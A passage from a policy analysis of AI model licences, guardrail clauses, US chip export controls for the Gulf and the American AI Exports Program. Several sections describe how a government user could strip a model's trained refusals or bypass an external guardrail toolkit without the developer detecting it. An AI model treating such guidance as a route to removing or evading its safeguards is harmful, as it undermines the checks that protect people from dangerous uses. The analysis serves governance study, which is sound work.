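Under the September and October 2025 versions, the ministry could keep its rights by adding a substitute guardrail. It might restrict the altered model to a few named virologists and have a second official review their questions. It is hard to predict whether this would count as "substantially similar" to a refusal. The access limit would block most of the people the refusal was meant to block, but it would do so based on their identity, not the content of their questions. The words "appropriate for your use case" favour the ministry.

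Under the Nemotron licence, the April 2026 agreement or OpenMDW-1.1, the ministry could remove every refusal in the model and give the result to any other government agency, and Nvidia could do nothing about it. If an analyst used the modified model to plan an attack, criminal law would apply, but the licence would remain in force.

Nvidia would have struggled to discover the change under any of these texts, because none of them lets it audit users or requires users to report anything. The paid software licence, by contrast, allows audits and data collection. Some download pages require contact details, as one did for a model released under the September 2025 terms, so Nvidia may know that somebody at the ministry took a copy, but it would not know what the ministry did with it. The ministry could also get the model elsewhere, because every version of the licence allows redistribution. Unsloth,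 a company that repackages models to run on smaller machines, already offers its own copy of an Nvidia model, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

Nvidia could still learn of the change through a leak, or from one of its engineers who notices it while helping the ministry with something else. The ministry might also publish its altered model, and then anyone could test whether it still refuses. But a government that had removed a refusal so it could use the model for sensitive work would be unlikely to publish it.

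### Objections to the clause and the case for keeping it

Developers disliked the clause partly because it made their rights insecure. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, Reddit user __JockY__ welcomed the new Nemotron terms for removing the "rug-pull clauses", meaning terms that let a company take a product away after people have built on it. A small firm that had spent months adapting a model could lose the right to sell its work if Nvidia judged that a change had weakened a guardrail.

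The 2025 wording was also very broad, covering anything that would "reduce the efficacy" of a guardrail, whether or not the user intended it. Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can weaken its refusals as a side effect, so a tax authority that trained a model on its own correspondence might have ended its licence without knowing. The exception for substitutes would have been little help, since users would be unlikely to replace a guardrail they didn't know they had weakened. The clause is hard to reconcile with the same licence's assurance that users are free to create derivative models.

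Some users have good reasons to remove a guardrail deliberately. The epidemiologists are one example, and a team that generates only footage of warehouse shelves might reasonably do it to save memory. According to Nvidia, moving the guardrails off the graphics processor reduced the memory needed by the smaller Cosmos 1.0 text-to-video model from 74 to about 57 gigabytes.

Restrictions on use also raise an objection of principle. They generally fail the Open Source Definition, the standard that most open-source developers accept, which forbids licences from discriminating against people or fields of work. Nvidia's change is visible in ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference database, which lists the October 2025 NVIDIA licence as "Proprietary Free" and the Nemotron licence of two months later as "Permissive". The label matters in practice because many organisations approve permissive licences routinely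 and send others to their lawyers.

The clause could be useful even if Nvidia had no way to catch a determined government breaking it. Most organisations that use open models are companies with legal departments, and many will obey a licence whether or not anyone checks. The clause also gave Nvidia grounds to ask a hosting site to take down a published copy with the safeguards removed. Published copies are easy to find, unlike a ministry's private one, and they spread further. A ministry official who opposed removing one of the model's refusals could also have pointed to the licence and asked for a substitute safeguard.

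Someone who wanted an unguarded model could often have found one elsewhere. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes under Apache 2.0. Anyone who disliked Nvidia's clause could use Alibaba's model instead, without Nvidia's additional training. This limits what a single company's licence can achieve, although the same could be said of almost any safeguard on an open model.

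On balance, the October 2025 version looks like a reasonable compromise. It allowed the epidemiologists to do their work but required them to replace any guardrails they removed. Its worst fault was the risk that someone would lose their rights by accident, which Nvidia could have fixed by limiting the clause to deliberate changes. Instead, Nvidia dropped the whole clause. When the company adopted OpenMDW-1.1, Briski praised it as a "simpler, more consistent standard" and did not mention guardrails.

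The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, has been reviewing OpenMDW-1.1 since August 2026 and had not reached a decision when Open Source For You reported on the review. In a follow-up message on 20 August, Dolan noted that much of the discussion concerned whether a licence may end when a user brings a copyright lawsuit. The only significant condition left in Nvidia's current terms therefore protects model developers from litigation, and that condition is also controversial.

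### Use restrictions in other open licences

Meta's Llama 2 licence instead lists forbidden uses, among them military work, espionage and weapons development. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks the rules, and the user must then delete the model. The list mainly covers how people use Llama 2, whereas Nvidia's clause covered what they did to the model itself. If the health ministry had used Llama 2, the licence would probably have allowed it to remove the refusal for outbreak research, but not for a weapons programme.

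Llama's rules address what people fear more directly than Nvidia's guardrail clause does, but they are harder to check. Anyone with a copy of an altered model can ask it dangerous questions and see whether it refuses, whereas Meta would need to see a ministry's work to find out whether it uses a model for espionage.

Other restrictions in open licences protect the developer's income. Liquid AI's *LFM License* ends commercial rights for companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue. Llama 2's licence requires the largest technology companies to ask Meta for a separate licence. Nvidia's November 2023 licence barred people from using Nvidia's models to improve other companies' language models. A ministry that sees "restricted" in a licence summary should therefore check what the restriction is for.

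Nvidia has also written much stricter terms than the ones it applied to Nemotron. The NVIDIA Community Model License of 15 April 2025 bans weakening guardrails in the original model or any adapted version. Any breach ends the licence without notice. The user must then destroy all copies and, if Nvidia asks, certify this in writing. Most downloaded models must also run on Nvidia's paid AI Enterprise software when used in production. Nvidia therefore already had terms for tying a model to software that it can audit, but it loosened the terms for its open models.

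Nvidia's paid software still carries the Trustworthy AI terms, which the company kept in its May 2026 version. If a ministry runs Nemotron on AI Enterprise, the software's terms therefore still ban illegal uses, although the model's licence no longer does. The ministry can avoid this ban by running the model on free software.

### Safety tools that the buyer may ignore

Nvidia supplies tools for building guardrails instead of requiring them. The best known is NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit that sits between users and the model. It can check a user's message before it reaches the model, and the model's answer before it reaches the user. It can also keep a conversation to approved topics and control which documents or other programs the model may use. The ministry writes these rules and can change them without retraining the model.

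To recognise dangerous messages, the toolkit can use a safety model, a smaller AI model trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe. This is a better option than a simple rule that looks for particular words. Nvidia publishes several safety models, including Nemotron 3 Content Safety. Its older *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* combines four components that screen requests for video. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists NemoClaw, a set of privacy and security controls. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia added Model Risk Bench, a framework companies can use to assess a model's risks.

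These tools suit a careful buyer. The health ministry could use NeMo Guardrails to build the kind of substitute that the October 2025 licence called for, so that the altered model would answer questions about mutations only from the virology team. A national regulator could read the rules, which would be easier to inspect than a refusal trained into the weights.

The toolkit's guardrails would also be easier to remove. An administrator can delete a rule in a minute, or bypass the toolkit by connecting an application directly to the model. Nvidia's page for Cosmos-Reason2-8B makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms", but the licence then in force still required them to preserve or replace the guardrails that came with the model. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a ministry can choose not to install the toolkit and also remove the model's refusals.

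The safety models may come with more rules than the models they guard. Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail refers users to Meta's Llama 2 licence as well as Nvidia's own. ScanCode's entry for the Nemotron licence links Nemotron 3 Content Safety with Google's terms for its Gemma models, including Google's policy on prohibited uses. If those terms apply to the filter, as the links suggest, a ministry running Nemotron would accept Google's restrictions only by installing the filter.

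## Chip licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Exporters need the US government's permission to ship Nvidia's best chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which had covered China, to a much wider group of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Licensing lets US officials ask for things that Nvidia's contracts do not cover, such as a list of everyone who will rent the machines.

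The two main buyers are G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is OpenAI's partner in the Stargate UAE data centre, and Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both want far more chips than a ministry's office work would require.

### Vetting the data centre

An ordinary export licence covers a particular transaction, so the owner of a large data centre might need many. In October 2024 BIS created an alternative, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, and published its terms in the Federal Register (2024). Once an operator had passed one long review, American exporters could ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS expected about ten applications.

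Applicants had to explain how they would protect every site that held the chips. BIS asked about round-the-clock monitoring, which employees could enter the building or log in, and how the operator would log network activity and report a break-in. The operator also had to keep Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. It had to disclose its links with governments, armed forces and blacklisted organisations, and name its current and potential customers unless the law prevented it. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would then decide.

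An approved operator could use the chips only in its own authorised facilities. Every six months it had to report which chips it held, how it was using their computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share. US officials could inspect the records on site. BIS could add further conditions, such as a cap on the computing power the operator sold to "entities or countries of concern", and could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

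Under these terms, the US government can learn much more about a data centre than Nvidia can from its performance data. A customer list would show, for instance, that the interior ministry was renting a thousand processors, if the operator filled it in honestly.

The operator's government also had to approach the Commerce and State departments and give assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. Involving the government makes sense because even a company that promises to keep outsiders away from its servers cannot guarantee that the state will never order it to let them in.

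BIS did not define "safe" use, and a government that broke its commitments would face diplomatic pressure or a halt to further exports rather than a lawsuit. The conditions could also lapse while the chips were still in use. If a chip stopped needing a licence for that country, perhaps because newer models had overtaken it, the operator no longer had to meet the licence's conditions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

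In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. The rule largely exempted 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, kept the strict existing limits on China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and set quotas for all other countries, including the Gulf states.

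BIS expressed the quotas in "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The last column below shows roughly how many H100s each quota would cover.

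| Who could receive the chips | Maximum TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, under an exception for small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A government could get up to double the national quota by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The allowances for vetted companies came on top of that quota, so companies could get more chips by accepting inspections and security measures. BIS set these allowances to keep each company about 12 months behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

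American cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group. A company like Microsoft could therefore have built data centres in Abu Dhabi, but only for a small share of its AI computing power.

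The rule also covered model weights, which US export controls had not previously singled out. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse licences for exports outside the allied countries. The control did not apply to open-weight models, closed models no more capable than the best open one, or open models that had been modestly retrained.

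It also did not restrict access over the internet. An Emirati ministry could have sent questions to the newest American model, but G42 would have struggled to get a copy of its weights. An American company could still have stored the weights in its own Gulf data centre if it met certain security requirements. Installing a leading closed model on a buyer's premises, as Google does with Gemini, would have become much harder outside the allied group, which did not include Singapore.

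BIS gave safety as well as security reasons for this. One was that anyone who has a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards. A terrorist group that got a copy might keep the model's full abilities permanently. BIS also argued that releasing each generation of models gradually would leave time to understand its risks and develop protections before the weights spread.

This was the closest US chip policy came to the AI laboratories' frontier safety frameworks. But the rule set its threshold by the amount of computation used in training, which BIS considered a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, rather than by the results of dangerous-capability tests. A model above the threshold would have needed the same licence whether or not it gave useful help with pathogens. The US AI Safety Institute's role was to help judge how capable the best open model was, so that exporters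 knew which closed models were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided a year later that this announcement was itself a rule. The announcement therefore could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The office could not make BIS enforce anything, so the decision mainly added to the confusion.

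For about eighteen months, the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that officials had promised not to enforce. The exceptions to that promise were unclear enough that on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that it still required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights. Anyone who wants to keep a closed model's weights out of the Gulf now has to rely on the developer's own caution or a specific government order, like the contested one against Anthropic in June.

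### The Gulf approvals

Microsoft had a large stake in the Gulf before any of these rules existed. In 2024 it said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The investment came with an intergovernmental assurance agreement, under which the companies made commitments to the American and Emirati governments about the secure and responsible use of AI. Like the later data-centre authorisation, the agreement combines a company's promises with the involvement of its government.

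Microsoft has also obtained US licences for Nvidia chips in its own data centres in the UAE. Microsoft can close a customer's account, and US prosecutors can pursue the company in the United States without Emirati cooperation. If G42 owns the chips, US officials depend more heavily on the licence and on Emirati cooperation.

They accepted that dependence on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The figure is an upper limit, not a delivery count, and it measures computing power, so a company that chose weaker chips could presumably buy more of them. The common shorthand of 35,000 chips each is slightly wrong because it omits both qualifications.

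The approvals let each company buy more computing power at once than the abandoned Diffusion Rule's basic quota would have allowed its whole country by the end of 2027. That quota was 790 million TPP, which 35,000 chips would exceed if each had a TPP of about 22,600. This is less than one and a half times the TPP of an H100, and the GB300 is well above it. The comparison is less striking for a vetted company, which would have had a larger allowance of its own.

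The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, adds that BIS was "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance. This statement comes from the licensing authority, so it is better evidence than a company's assurance about itself, but it gives only the subjects of the conditions, not their details. The October 2024 authorisation shows what security and reporting requirements can involve, such as customer lists and inspections, but G42 and Humain may not have accepted the same ones.

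BIS also has leverage that does not depend on the wording. Particle's *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a news digest, reports that Humain plans to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia processors. The first approval would cover around 6 per cent of them if all were the same type. A company waiting for the other 94 per cent has a strong reason to answer inspectors' questions. That reason will weaken as more chips arrive, although Humain would still want the next generation.

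### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Despite this licensing, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could still rent one in another country and use it over the internet. BIS had long held that such remote use, like access to cloud software, was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. This applies wherever the data centre and the subsidiary that signs the rental contract are located, so operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

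Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi wants to rent 1,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the arrangement needs a licence. If the data centre rented out only 700, the total would be 11.1 million and this control would not apply. But the operator could not avoid the limit by splitting 1,400 chips evenly between two buildings if it ran them as a single linked system.

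The operator would also need a licence if the chips arrived for Emirati customers and it later decided to rent them to the carmaker, even if it had not been a party to the original export. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS mentions "future export restrictions" as the penalty for missing this deadline.

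The rule is less strict than a ban on Chinese cloud customers. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not see the same national security threat in them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

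The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting duties. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

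The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the five, but this does not indicate special trust, because the rule also restores the older licence requirement for several groups of countries. Both states were in one of those groups when BIS extended its controls in 2023. For a new data centre in Abu Dhabi, officials may therefore have to be satisfied about the buyer and, separately, about any large Chinese customer.

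BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements, or lower their status in the export-control system. It may also blacklist or temporarily ban the people and companies involved. These threats give host governments a reason to police the data centres on their territory.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology (2026)*, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI. The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also think some of its claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements could be challenged.

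### What the conditions leave out

In another version of the earlier example, the interior ministry that wants to identify likely protest organisers from phone records rents 10,000 processors from a licensed data centre in its own capital. The operator guards the building well, employs nobody from a blacklisted organisation and has no Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule would not restrict the ministry, however many processors it used, because the ministry is not headquartered in a country the rule covers. A Chinese carmaker would face more scrutiny, even if it only designed car parts.

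The terms of the October 2024 authorisation are more promising, because the operator would have to list the ministry as a customer and describe what it was doing. BIS said it wanted on-site reviews to guard against "misuse" of computing resources as well as diversion. If the operator's report was honest, officials could object and threaten to revoke the authorisation.

But they would have no published condition to cite. The authorisation bars only the weapons-related and military uses that US export law already restricts. BIS's examples of extra conditions concern security, inspections and access by people or countries of concern. None forbids a state from using the chips against its own citizens. The assurance of "safe and secure use" might cover the project, but it came from the same government that runs the ministry.

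In the Diffusion Rule, BIS listed mass surveillance and other human-rights violations among the harms that advanced AI could assist. It also told reviewers to check exports of certain less powerful chips to China and other embargoed countries for military or intelligence ties that raised human-rights concerns. Such a check can keep chips from a particular buyer, but it does not restrict how an approved buyer uses them.

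These licences have even less to do with model behaviour. The October 2024 terms do not require an operator to test models that its customers train for dangerous capabilities, or to preserve a model's refusals. The Diffusion Rule tried to prevent the removal of safeguards by restricting access to model weights, which would not have worked for open models. The November 2026 rule concerns who uses the computing power.

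Humain has an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the two plan to deploy xAI's chatbot, Grok, across Saudi Arabia. Particle describes the partnership in terms of capacity, with xAI as the first customer for a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts. A chip licence can require Humain to physically secure that data centre and report who rents it, but whether Grok will help a user design a pathogen or answer questions about the royal family depends on how xAI trains it and what filters the two companies have agreed on.

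Someone must also decide who keeps the conversation records and whether the Saudi police can see them. An American company that runs the service and holds the records could at least contest a police request. If Humain held them, the request would go from one Saudi institution to another. In both cases, a rigorous security requirement would protect the records from Chinese hackers but wouldn't address police access.

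### The case for and against the approvals

Defenders see the approvals as a way to keep the Gulf on American technology. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes them as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy" that took shape after President Trump visited the region in May 2025. He argues that making the security requirements a standard gives emerging markets a reason to choose American systems over Chinese ones. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, presents the UAE as a trusted partner that is also investing in American data centres, energy and chip production.

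The argument about China is serious. If Washington refused to sell and G42 bought Chinese processors instead, US officials would get no reports and no right to inspect. A few very large data centres with known owners are also easier to check than servers passing through intermediaries like Megaspeed. The claim about a common standard is weaker, because other countries can hardly adopt one from the phrase "rigorous security and reporting requirements" alone.

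The Diffusion Rule is still the best official statement of the case against large exports. In it, BIS argued that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, to any foreign destination increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer has passed a review and the country is an ally. BIS therefore wanted the largest clusters of chips to stay in places where the risk was comparatively low. The Gulf approvals reverse that preference and rely on conditions to manage the risk.

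Another objection is that BIS, like Nvidia, can stop only future shipments. A government that expelled the inspectors would keep its data centre and might be able to use it for years. Defenders can reply that the government would lose its supply of new chips, which should deter both Gulf states as long as the best chips are American.

The approvals are a reasonable gamble as a defence against smuggling, and the reporting conditions improve the odds if officials read the reports. They do much less to protect Saudi or Emirati dissidents. BIS could change this by extending an existing rule. A Chinese company already needs a licence to use more than 12 million TPP of computing power in a foreign data centre, and BIS could require the same licence before an interior ministry or intelligence service rents that much.

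## The US programme that promotes complete AI packages abroad

The Commerce Department, which decides whether Nvidia's chips may go to Abu Dhabi, also helps American companies find foreign buyers. Its American AI Exports Program gives diplomatic and financial support to groups of companies that together offer a country everything from chips to finished applications. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, in line with the government's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence". The programme's published rules cover the companies' ownership in detail but do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

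### What the government offers

President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The order aims to spread American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2025), which runs the programme, asked for public comments in October 2025 and opened applications on 1 April 2026.

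The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for applicants. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that can deliver a complete package but need not have a buyer yet. American officials present the selected packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". According to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy institute IAPS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said many governments, especially in poorer countries, struggle to navigate what the American tech industry offers. Chinese companies sell them packages that are easier to understand.

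A selected consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, priority review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. Officials decide which of these it receives, and selection does not guarantee a licence or a loan. The financing tools listed in the executive order include direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

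The credit would not greatly increase the total financing open to American companies, even if all of it went to AI. Before the call for proposals, IAPS calculated that the Export-Import Bank could lend about $100 billion more under its legal limit, and that the government's development finance corporation had $11 billion available. A quicker export licence could be worth more than the credit to a consortium selling to the Gulf, because the consortium needs a licence to ship the best chips there.

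The order also directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to examine foreign rules that may make American products less competitive. If a country required every foreign model to pass a safety test before its ministries used it, American diplomats might treat the test as a trade barrier.

### Who may take part

Each package must cover five layers, although a sale may use only some of them. The ownership rules differ by layer and are strictest about "countries of concern", a category that includes China and is defined in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

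| Layer | What it includes | Main ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | US content of at least 51 per cent by value normally suffices; products from country-of-concern companies must be disclosed |
| Data | Systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data | No member based in, or majority-owned from, a country of concern |
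| Models | AI models and systems | Owner of the model at least 51 per cent American, with no country-of-concern control |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for particular uses, such as healthcare or defence | Same as for data |

An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member", and the American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. Foreign companies can join as ordinary members. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. South Korea's Naver could provide the model in a package for South Korea, but not in one for Vietnam, if the commerce secretary decided that this served American interests.

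The rules are more lenient for open-weight models. A consortium can use one from a French developer, for example, if a qualifying American company installs, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. The programme excludes Chinese open models. The notice has no rule for models that American companies have built on Chinese ones, such as Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which Nvidia trained from an Alibaba model, so it is unclear whether a consortium could include them.

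The rules are also loose for local partners, the companies in the buyer's country that install the system, train its users and maintain it. They must not come from a country of concern, but a consortium usually doesn't have to name them in its proposal, so American officials could approve a package without knowing who they will be. A local partner may deal with a ministry every day, and it may be the only company with a direct contract.

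### Security measures but no capability tests

The lead company must describe "the privacy and security measures that the consortium will include" to protect its software and AI systems. It must also name the American cybersecurity standards these measures would meet, or comparable standards suited to the buyer's country. The International Trade Administration gives two examples from NIST, the US standards agency. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk, and Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum controls for federal computer systems.

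A consortium could satisfy this requirement with encryption, restricted logins and a plan for handling break-ins. These measures help security, especially by protecting model weights, but they would not show whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The notice does not require that evidence, a frontier safety framework or results from any other dangerous-capability test. Its specific eligibility rules for models concern ownership.

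The notice also does not list forbidden uses or mention human rights. Its examples of possible applications include defence, law and government administration, none of which appeared in the executive order's list. Applicants must identify uses and customers that might raise export-control or other national security issues, but a pre-set consortium can leave out the customer at this stage because it may not have one yet.

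A consortium that offers interior ministries a system for searching phone records could meet the ownership rules and protect the records well without explaining how it would stop a ministry from using them to find protest organisers. Officials could still reject the package, because they consider "end-use, end-user, cybersecurity, and other risk-mitigation considerations" when judging national security. That wording allows but does not require them to ask about surveillance or pathogen tests.

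Companies can include their own usage policies, filters and test results, but the selection process gives them little incentive to do so. The department does not rank proposals or limit the number of winners, so a consortium with thorough safety testing does not displace one without it.

The notice also sets up no regular reporting on how customers use a package after its selection, and no procedure for removing it from the menu if they misuse it. The US government's leverage comes mainly from its ability to withhold benefits. Federal lenders keep their own underwriting standards, so a loan could carry conditions that the programme does not impose.

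A foreign ministry could easily miss these gaps. *AI Consortia*, the Department of Commerce's web page for the programme, describes the packages on the menu as "vetted". A buyer might reasonably assume that the US government has tested the models, but the published process requires only a review of the consortium's proposal.

### The first 33 consortia

The Commerce Department had reported 78 applications in July, and on 16 November 2026 it named 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. The selected consortia receive government support, but selection does not give them a contract with a foreign buyer.

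Salesforce, an American business-software company, also leads a consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the consortium's package as running on Salesforce's cloud architecture and using its data-management subsidiary, Informatica. The package's AI agents can run on Salesforce's xGen models or on models from other companies. A ministry choosing this package would therefore still have to find out which model would answer its questions, what tests that model had passed and who would keep the records.

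The selected companies are selling American systems as a dependable choice, but the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while consortia were still applying to the programme. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order on 13 June, and applications closed on 30 June. A place on the programme's menu would not have protected a package built on either model from the order.

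The department has also announced a second route, for "on-demand" consortia formed around a specific sale. Applications are due to open on 30 November. These groups need to provide only the layers that the sale requires, so a group selling chips to a national data centre might not have to offer a model or an application. This makes the programme more useful to companies but weakens a possible safeguard that complete packages offer.

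IAPS had suggested that chips would be much less likely to be diverted or misused if they ran only American models for applications agreed in advance. The April notice already allowed buyers to take part of a package and did not limit them to the applications in the proposal. A chips-only sale would be even further from what IAPS suggested. But an on-demand consortium plans to serve a particular customer, so officials can at least ask who the customer is and what it wants the chips for.

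### Would Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

Supporters of the programme argue that countries will buy AI from someone and that the seller will gain lasting influence. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment from a national security think tank, presents exports as a way to cement the American lead over China. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for developing and using AI will spread with the technology.

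The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues for moving quickly because, once a government has built its systems on a Chinese platform, switching becomes more expensive and the original assumptions about governance tend to remain after the contract ends. This is plausible, since a tax authority that has connected its databases to one cloud and trained its staff on it would be reluctant to move to another.

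CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes a Chinese alternative, the "AI in a box" packages that Alibaba and Huawei market to customers without much technical expertise. The packages reportedly combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models. This description supports Kratsios's point about convenience, but it does not establish how well the packages work or how many governments have bought them.

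The threat of a switch to Chinese technology is probably most realistic for small and poorer countries, because a ministry that wants a chatbot and a few servers has more alternatives to Nvidia than a Gulf company that wants hundreds of thousands of advanced processors. IAPS suspects that American companies neglect poorer countries because they offer less revenue, which would give the government a good reason to step in there. The International Trade Administration says that proposals generally have a stronger case where American help could sway a choice between US technology and technology from a country of concern, but it can select a package for any foreign market.

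As a result, the programme may support sales that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as "economic statecraft" instead of approving deals that companies would pursue regardless. Salesforce, for instance, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Another sale to one of those governments would be weak evidence that the programme kept China out.

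How a Chinese or American supplier could use its influence depends on the delivery route. For the ministry, the difference is which foreign government might pressure the supplier.

The published terms for open models offer little evidence that American technology comes with stricter rules. Neither Alibaba's licence for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct nor Nvidia's for its current Nemotron models forbids mass surveillance or requires a government to keep a model's refusals, so an interior ministry looking for protest organisers would have the same freedom with either. However, these licences cover only the models. Alibaba and Huawei set their requirements for governments that buy chips and cloud services in contracts, and Kratsios's argument is about ease of purchase, not contract terms.

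American suppliers have an advantage in published safety policies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have frontier safety frameworks, while METR listed none for China's Zhipu. One Chinese company is a small sample, but a government worried about dangerous capabilities would have some reason to prefer the three American companies. The exports programme does not guarantee this advantage, because an American start-up with no safety framework could supply the model in a selected package if it met the ownership rules.

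### Attaching safety terms to federal support

Some of the programme's supporters would resist further conditions. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2025) argued that the programme should expand American companies' ability to export AI, "not gatekeep" it. Companies can also avoid the programme's conditions by selling without federal help. They can send chips to many countries without a licence now that the Bureau of Industry and Security has formally withdrawn the Diffusion Rule.

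Others have proposed stronger terms, mostly about security. The America First Policy Institute wants "rigorous and consistent security rules for exports" to stop adversaries from obtaining chips or cloud computing. IAPS suggested requiring consortia to document how they would prevent diversion and keep their services from aiding an adversary's military.

IFP, a technology policy think tank, comes closer to a safety condition. It recommends that exports include "sovereign evaluation capabilities", the tools for a country to test AI systems itself, in consultation with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. A health ministry could then check how a model handled questions about animal viruses before giving it to epidemiologists, and again after its own engineers changed it. IFP presents this as a way to build trust in American products. But giving buyers the tools would not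 require anyone to use them or make federal support depend on the results.

The department could require each consortium to state which dangerous-capability tests its models had undergone, summarise the results for the buyer in confidence, and explain which safeguards would still work after delivery. The explanation of safeguards matters most for air-gapped installations. This requirement would be modest and need not turn the programme into a second licensing system.

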